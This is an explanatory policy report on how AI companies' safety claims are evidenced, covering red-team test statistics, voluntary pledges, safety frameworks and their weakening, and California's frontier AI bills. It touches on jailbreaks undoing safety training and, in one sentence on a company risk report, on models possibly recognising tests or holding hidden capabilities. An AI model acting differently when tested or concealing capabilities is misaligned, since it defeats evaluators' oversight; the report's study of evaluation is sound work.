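# Safety claims for generative AI in policy debates: what is asserted, what has been shown, and how outside review could close the gap

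## What counts as a safety claim, a concession and proof

Generative AI refers to artificial intelligence systems that produce text, images, code or actions in response to instructions. It includes chatbots, as well as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws identify them by the computing power or money used to train them, or by the developer's revenue.

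Since 2023, companies that build generative AI have told lawmakers and regulators that their systems are safe or that they are working to make them safe. Many have also asked for exemptions, protection from lawsuits or lighter laws, or for strict laws to be overridden. Critics tell the same officials that the systems are dangerous and ask for tougher rules. Either side may be right in a given case, so officials who have to act need to know exactly what each speaker is claiming and what evidence supports it.

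### Claims and concessions

A safety claim is a statement that a system, a safeguard or a company's practice keeps a given harm below some level. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. Public statements often leave out both the harm and the level, as in "Our model is safe." The claim "Fewer than one in ten thousand requests for help with a nerve agent gets a usable answer" includes both, and a tester could show it to be false.

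Statutes sometimes define the harm that a safety claim concerns. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and requires large developers to publish risk assessments that disclose any part outside evaluators played. A vague statement is harder to prove false than a precise one, so such a ban probably burdens companies that make precise claims the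 most.

A regulatory concession is any easing of the law that benefits AI developers or deployers. One kind is a waiver, in which a regulator suspends a rule for one company or product. For example, a state might let an AI system renew prescriptions, which otherwise only licensed clinicians may do. Another kind is a liability shield, which blocks lawsuits against a company that meets stated conditions. For example, a shield could prevent the victims of a disaster from suing a developer that had published a safety report.

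Legislators can also weaken or delay a law while it is still a bill. An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits of developers, but only from 2030, because a California Assembly committee wanted to give a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, amendments removed the audit requirement. Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's. In the American debate on AI, the word usually refers to federal law overriding state law, but state law can also override local law. The California Legislature's *SB 53* overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

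None of these is necessarily improper. A rule written for human clinicians may fit software badly, and a waiver may be the sensible way to find out. But they expose the public to risk, and the usual reason given for thinking that risk is small is the claim of safety.

### Grades of evidence

Strict proof of safety is not available. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare testing a language model with testing ordinary software, where even a simple program has more possible paths than anyone could try. Inferring reliability from a sample of tests is a prediction that rests on assumptions about the untested cases. They add that attackers keep finding prompts that defeat a model's safety training, and that fewer than 100 examples can undo that training in a model that outsiders can retrain. They conclude that developers can test the trustworthiness of such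 systems imperfectly but cannot guarantee it.

A workable standard therefore has to be less strict. Demonstrated safety means a safety claim backed by evidence that bears on the claim as worded and that someone other than the claimant can check. The list below ranks kinds of evidence by how well others can check them, roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. Bare assertion. An executive tells a committee that the product is safe and describes no test.
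2. Unpublished internal test. The company reports that it tested the system but keeps the methods and results. When Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it did so without a key safety report, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune. Until such a report appears, nobody outside can tell a thorough test from a careless one.
3. Published internal test. Google DeepMind now posts evaluation results and mitigation plans in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. (Other companies call the document a system card.) Readers can look for mistakes in the method, but the company still chose which tests to run and which to print.
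4. Outside test on the company's terms. Outsiders try the system, while the company picks them, sets their time and access, and may decide what becomes public.
5. Independent test with adequate access. The testers choose their own questions, see enough of the system to answer them, and publish what they find whether or not the company likes it.
6. Audit against a standard. An outside party with access to non-public information compares the system or the company with criteria fixed beforehand, and reports a conclusion. Audits differ in depth, which the proposed AI Assurance Levels are meant to grade.

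This order ranks evidence by how much an outsider can verify, which can be a misleading guide to quality. A careful internal experiment may be more informative than a hasty outside one, and an audit against a standard with no real requirements proves very little. The same order applies to critics' evidence. A screenshot of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, with no record of the prompt or settings, is close to bare assertion, while a written procedure that anyone can repeat ranks much higher.

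### Matching the claim to the test

Evidence that anyone can check may still not support the claim it is offered for. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), offers a three-step method for catching this. The first step is to name the object of the claim, which may be a criterion that can be measured directly, like accuracy at arithmetic, or a construct that can't, like intelligence. The second is to state plainly what is being claimed about that object, for instance that a model can serve as a calculator. The third is to ask whether the experiment supports that statement. High scores on standard mathematics tests are decent support for the calculator claim, but high scores on Olympiad problems are poor support for the claim that a model is intelligent.

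Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for scoring models) of 448 graduate-level science questions, on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, and hardly any to a claim about general reasoning. Their brief concentrates on claims about capability, but they intend the method for claims about risk as well.

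In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to offer widely without safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* includes an example of a safety claim, describing the model as "made safe for general use".

"Safe" is a construct, so the checker has to define it in terms of something measurable. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically hands certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. With this design, the checker would need to measure how often the hand-off happens when it should and how much harm a person could do with Opus 4.8's answers. A testable version of the claim might be that when a member of the public asks for help with a cyberattack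 or a biological weapon, openly or in disguise, the hand-off catches all but a stated share of attempts, and the weaker model's answers add little to what that person could already do.

Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that before release the company had run internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming (testing by people or programs that try to make a system fail) and external adversarial testing. These are the right type of test for the reworded claim, because adversarial testers try disguised requests. Whether the tests support the claim depends on how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were and what share of the attempts succeeded. Penn also told Fortune (2026) that the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". On its own, this statement of confidence belongs on the lowest rung.

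Salaudeen and colleagues divide the last step into five questions, and applying them to Fable 5 reveals further gaps. The first is whether the tests covered every relevant case. "General use" includes harms far outside hacking and biology, such as bad advice to a person in crisis. The second is whether the scores agree with an already validated measure. The third is whether they capture resistance to misuse or only the refusal of familiar wordings. The fourth is whether they will hold among real users, who have more time than testers. The fifth is what follows from acting on the scores. Penn conceded that some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model at first.

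### What a clean test can show

The evidence for a safety claim is often that testers made a certain number of attempts and saw no failures. Readers can use simple arithmetic to work out how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a system fails on any one use with probability p, and suppose the tests are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the odds on the next. The chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance at 5%:

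(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound.

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A system that fails in 1% of uses would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty, and it would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but these tests alone are not enough to determine that.

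Doctors faced this problem earlier. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the 3/n rule at a time when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule under regulatory requirements when a trial finds no case of a suspected side effect. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should also ask how hard the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Similar questions apply to the safety claims in a system card.

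*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the research arm of a security company, applies the rule to AI. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%, a tester must run 299 prompts without a failure if the harm rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and almost 300,000 if it is one in 100,000. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore more than large enough to test for common harms. But a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would have no failures on it 59% of the time.

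The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur calculates it for a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially thinks a given harm rate and half that rate are equally likely. This regulator should want 915 test prompts with no harmful response if the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur argues that for rare catastrophes, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

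Two assumptions hold the arithmetic up, and real tests strain both. One is independence. Test writers tend to produce prompts in families, by rewording a template, and a model that handles one member of a family will probably handle its siblings. Statisticians discount for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. Three hundred prompts then carry roughly the information of 158, and the bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. (Kaur treats this substitution as a first approximation only.)

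Published reports seldom give enough detail to make the correction. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 records that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for four of 328 test prompts. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among them. A claim about use would need that number, because users receive individual responses.

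The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and it is not valid if they don't. If a model's failures are concentrated in a kind of request that the public makes every day but the testers hardly tried, passing every test is compatible with any failure rate in practice. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, and an adversarial benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what attackers type.

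The same arithmetic limits what critics can claim. Someone who finds one harmful answer among 520 prompts has shown that the model can produce one, which no number of clean tests could rule out, but not that it does so often. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520, so a single failure favours a rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by nearly seven to one. For rarer harms, a single failure instead favours the higher of two rates, and it is stronger evidence than a test with no failures.

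Skilled red-teaming is still useful despite the large numbers. Kaur imagines a campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, as much as they would after some 4,400 clean benchmark prompts against a harm rate of 0.1%. But someone has to establish those two percentages, and the higher one requires trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models and almost never report the result.

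### Safety techniques as legal arguments

AI companies can also use tests and safeguards to shape the law. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) build on a 2003 article by Tim Wu about file-sharing networks such as Napster and KaZaA, whose design made copyright harder to enforce. Wu distinguished between avoidance and change. Avoidance reduces the burden of an existing law by making breaches harder to detect or by moving conduct into a form the law does not cover. Change means securing more favorable law, mostly by lobbying. Wu treated code mainly as a means of avoidance, but Yew and Judge argue that AI companies' technical work now serves both purposes.

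They place encryption, training methods that leave data on users' devices, and artificial data on the side of avoidance. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encrypted records to match purchases in shops with advertisements people had seen online. Privacy laws generally apply to information that identifies a person, and Google said encryption kept such information from both companies. In its 2021 comments on the European Union's draft AI Act, Google argued that privacy-protecting techniques would prevent it from showing that it complied with the draft's rules on datasets.

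Change is the part that directly concerns safety claims. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that the science of AI risk evaluation was "nascent" and that public effort should go into developing it. A year later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in response to a California bill that the immaturity of the field "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to support their voluntary safety frameworks but too immature to support a statute. These frameworks are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The same companies then fund research to improve the science, which gives the voluntary arrangement more authority.

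The two positions are not entirely contradictory, since a company can revise its own policy faster than a legislature can amend a law. But if the science is too weak to write into law, it is also too weak to show that voluntary testing is enough. The 3/n bound gives some idea of how weak it is for rare harms. Whether legislators should wait for better evidence is a separate dispute, which came up throughout the Californian debate.

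Yew and Judge support their interpretation with examples but do not measure how much the technical arguments influenced any law. For example, Google asked for open-source software to be exempt from the EU's AI Act, and the final act exempts much of it, but that alone does not establish that Google's request was the cause. Yew and Judge also say that a technique used in this way may still protect people. End-to-end encryption spares a messaging company the expense of answering demands for users' messages, and it also keeps those messages private. If a company gains from a safeguard, that is a reason to test whether the safeguard works, but it is not evidence either way.

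### Evidence in public comments

If companies use technical arguments to influence regulators, some of those arguments should appear in writing. American federal agencies publish proposed rules and requests for information, and anyone can submit comments, which go into a public file called a docket. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) gathered 40 dockets on AI from ten agencies and kept 2,664 comments after removing short comments, duplicates and mass mailings. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its output against documents they had marked up by hand, and compared types of commenter at equal comment length.

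Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation, and only private individuals cited less than businesses. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied on websites.

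The result bears on the theory of information capture, which holds that regulated companies gain control of a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues find little support for the view that public comments alone work this way. They did find heavy self-citation, though not only by businesses. Thirty-eight commenters, including universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work.

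A count of citations doesn't measure the quality of the cited work, and a website may hold a serious technical report. The dockets also cover AI policy in general, so the figures don't directly measure the evidence behind safety claims. Trade associations, which typically speak for industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so part of the industry's case may appear in their submissions instead of the firms' own. Tran and colleagues could not measure what effect the submissions had on regulators. They also point out that companies have a large advantage over other groups in lobbying, in the press and in testimony to Congress, none of which their data cover.

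## Voluntary company pledges in place of law, 2023 to 2026

Some safety claims take the form of promises. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The signatories promised to:

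- red-team their models, both in-house and with independent experts
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
- publish their models' abilities, limits and suitable uses
- do research on risks to society, such as threats to privacy and to children
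- develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

The full text was only three pages long and did not define what would count as keeping a promise. For example, companies promised to "work toward information sharing", which a single meeting might satisfy. The promise to limit access to model weights to "those whose job function requires it" is firmer because an auditor with the access records could check it.

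In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the framework should set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" and explain how the company will stay below them. A company that can't stay below them should not develop or deploy the model.

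By December 2025, four more companies had signed and 12 companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Mistral had signed but still had no framework in mid-2026.

### The pledges in arguments about law

If companies already do what a bill would require, the bill looks redundant. OpenAI came close to making this argument in a 2025 letter to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. It urged the state to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" with the safety frameworks that the US government and its allies were already advancing. The passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes does not name the White House or Seoul commitments. OpenAI may have meant those, but it could equally have meant its testing agreement with the US AI Safety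 Institute, a federal body.

A year earlier OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, arguing that requirements such as third-party evaluation and incident reporting would hinder innovation. It had already promised the White House that independent experts would help red-team its models. OpenAI was willing to promise some outside testing while resisting a law that would require it, but this doesn't show that it offered the promise as a substitute for the law.

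The pledges' effect on officials can also only be inferred. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". It attributed this to governments shifting their attention to competitiveness and growth, though the pledges may have taken pressure off lawmakers. Elsewhere, officials used the pledges as a model for binding rules. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to supply one.

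### Did companies keep the White House promises?

Researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched public documents for evidence on each. Where an indicator concerned a specific model, they used each company's leading model at the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

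The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps to market the models, but only five had reported safety evaluations.

Security of model weights was the weakest area. The researchers' summary gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Their detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which would leave ten companies at zero and raise the average to 23%. On either count, most signatories had published nothing to show that they were keeping their promise to protect model weights from theft.

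These scores measure disclosure, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. A company with excellent security may say little about it, partly because too much detail would help thieves. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated content, many of them because they made no audio or image models. Meta earned the point for child protection because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other behaviour contradicted it.

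### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

The Seoul pledge led to longer and more specific documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

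Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they calculate that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

Stelling and colleagues use an approach in which a framework should first state how much risk the company will tolerate, then pair each warning sign with a required level of protection. For instance, if a model passes a certain test of biological skill, its filters must block a stated share of dangerous requests. Finally, the company should explain why that level of protection keeps the remaining risk tolerable. If a framework included all of this, an outsider could ask for proof that the safeguards meet the company's own threshold.

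Every company scored below 25% on the first step, defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also pair thresholds with safeguards inconsistently. The Future of Life Institute records that xAI sets numerical thresholds for some risks but does not connect them to particular safeguards. Google DeepMind goes further and requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, when a model reaches a critical level of capability.

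Many companies also keep their discretion by writing that they "may consider" a pause, and it is often unclear who could order one. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. They scored what companies had written down, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires.

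### A graded index of nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies on more than their frameworks. For its Summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies, each in the domains they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

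| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

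The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but 2.28 is a C by the cut-offs that the other grades follow.

A main finding is that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. The most detailed example is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators in 2023 to require licences and external audits. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules such as mandatory testing before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly, and in 2026 it endorsed a frontier safety bill in Illinois.

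Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take AI risk as seriously as climate change, but trade groups that represent Google have opposed state safety bills. Elon Musk warns that AI could kill everyone, yet his company, xAI, takes no position on most policy questions. These cases suggest that a leader's stated concern about risk is a poor guide to how the company will lobby. Opposition to a bill does not prove that the concern is insincere, since a person can fear AI and still think a particular bill is badly drafted.

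The grades also reflect the institute's priorities. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering its survey, and on another for endorsing a statement it promoted that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Plans for existential risk make up a sixth of the overall grade. That weighting counts heavily against a company like Mistral, whose chief executive considers such fears a distraction. To earn an A for information sharing, a company must advocate stronger safety standards, so opposing a bill can lower its grade even if the bill is bad. The institute chose the reviewers, one of whom leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and it keeps their individual grades confidential.

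The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' statements and has to assume that official reports are true. It publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers who reject the grades can still use that evidence. The institute took its index's indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the low marks in both the index and the SaferAI study are weaker confirmation than low marks from two independent investigations would be.

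### How the pause pledges weakened

A company's promise to stop if safeguards fall behind is potentially the most expensive one in its safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned that promise.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a given capability, such as being able to help make dangerous weapons, the company had to apply stricter safeguards. If those safeguards weren't ready, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

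Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. It may also justify going ahead with a model partly by comparing its risks and safeguards with those of competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision.

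One of the three main reasons Anthropic gave for the change was that it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but said that its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act.

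The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and were prioritising growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the policy's higher standards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining the higher standards so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the policy's intent. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

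Outsiders can check the point about RAND most easily, and it is a fair objection to a company promising such security on its own. It is a weaker objection to promising a pause, because a company that can't secure a model can still decline to build it. The uncertainty about tests can support either side, as it can in the companies' case against prescriptive laws, because Anthropic can't show that the models are safe on this point either.

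People who had followed the policy disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence written in a personal capacity, points out that the text had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for giving a firmer impression. In a reply on LessWrong, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If so, the written pledge was weaker than the spoken one, and a lawmaker who relied on the spoken one would have been misled. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that some critics now consider every laboratory's safety commitments worthless.

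Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its safeguards in response to the risks that other developers' systems already pose. If it does, it must disclose the change publicly, avoid increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that if every company measures its risk against its rivals, each can relax its safeguards a little whenever another does, and standards can fall across the industry without any company appearing reckless.

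In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause, but none of the three offered to stop first. As the Future of Life Institute points out, all three positions depended on several well-funded companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the company wanted to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking, and that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. News reports disagreed about what was being delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause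 in general release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. If only release was paused, the company could still train a model and use it internally.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community when it delayed the release, and that its shares jumped on the news. The delay shows that a company can do more than its written policy requires, but the company can also resume whenever it likes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented Anthropic's voluntary actions as steps towards principles he was proposing for legislation, not as a substitute for law, and urged the federal government to provide for pauses in training.

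### What the pledges produced

The best argument for voluntary pledges is that outsiders would otherwise have had much less to check. SaferAI, for example, could score the frameworks of 12 companies because those companies had written them. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The timing suggests that Anthropic's policy had some influence, although the other two companies might have acted anyway. A pledge by one company also makes it harder for others to tell lawmakers that the same measure is impractical.

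The weakened policy does require more disclosure than the old one. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks part of its argument into numbered claims that critics can dispute one by one, such as the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

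The policy also commits Anthropic to a public list of goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One was to build an internal method for breaking its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything participants could find in the company's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal had a deadline and a standard for comparison, so the public could have seen a failure, but Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

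Disclosure has also made it easier to notice when companies weaken their pledges. Anthropic (2026) posts recent versions of its policy with the changes marked, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July. Stelling and colleagues found that other revisions were neither marked in this way nor explained, which makes it hard to tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a framework full of phrases like "may consider" would be hard to violate.

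## California: the audit requirement that was dropped

California has twice considered making frontier developers submit to outside audits. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024 with an audit requirement, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, lost its audit requirement before Newsom signed it in September 2025. That law requires large developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, but doesn't require anyone outside the company to check that they do.

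### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

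From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and reported on whether the developer had complied with the law. The developer would then have published a redacted copy of the report and given the state attorney general the full version on request.

The audit would have been stronger evidence than a company's own account. But the developer would have chosen the auditor, and much of the audit would have checked the developer's compliance with a protocol it had written itself.

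### The objections and the veto

OpenAI and other large technology companies fought the bill hard, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and founders out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks on this scale. Meta objected that developers would be responsible for what other people did with openly released models. These claims concern the effects of a law, and they could be right even if the models were dangerous.

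Anthropic's objection had more to do with evidence. It emphasised the immaturity of the science more than any other company did, but it did not reject legislation altogether. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators amended it to penalise companies mainly when their carelessness led to a catastrophe, rather than prescribe precautions in advance. Dario Amodei's warning against early, prescriptive laws is part of this argument. If nobody yet knows which tests work, a law that requires specific tests will probably require the wrong ones. Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's changes, and in August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

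Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said that it would impose strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. In his veto message, he added that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, and that regulation should rest on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do.

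Newsom's stated reasons don't depend on a claim that frontier models are safe, though the companies' safety claims may have influenced him in private. His remark about smaller models even suggests that the danger could extend beyond the models the bill covered. His reasons are also weak arguments against the audit requirement, because a law's omission of small models doesn't justify leaving large ones unchecked.

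### Should the law wait for evidence?

Newsom's call for empirical analysis and Anthropic's point about immature science raise the question of whether lawmakers should wait until researchers understand the risks better. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study by 13 authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm.

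There is a good case for caution because AI policy has no agreed standard for credible evidence, whereas medical regulators can ask for a randomised trial. The evidence is already strong for some harms, including scams and sexual images made without consent, but it is partial for others, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, and experts disagree sharply about them. Lawmakers also need to know how much risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine, since a rule aimed at the wrong point may impose a heavy burden while preventing little harm.

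But supporters of evidence-based policy don't necessarily want delay. Some want laws that produce evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose the results, and protecting researchers who probe models in good faith. They also want outside testers to say who paid them, how much access they had, and whether they were free to publish unfavorable results.

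In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) argues that waiting for clear proof of harm makes no sense when the companies that would face the rules do much of the safety research and have become more secretive about their results. The tobacco industry spent decades funding studies that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

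Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. That shows close ties between the faculty and the companies, but not that the money changed any result. Hiscott accepts that the comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because some AI executives publicise the dangers of their products. Hiscott suspects that some do so to persuade regulators to rely on them for guidance, but offers this only as a cynical interpretation.

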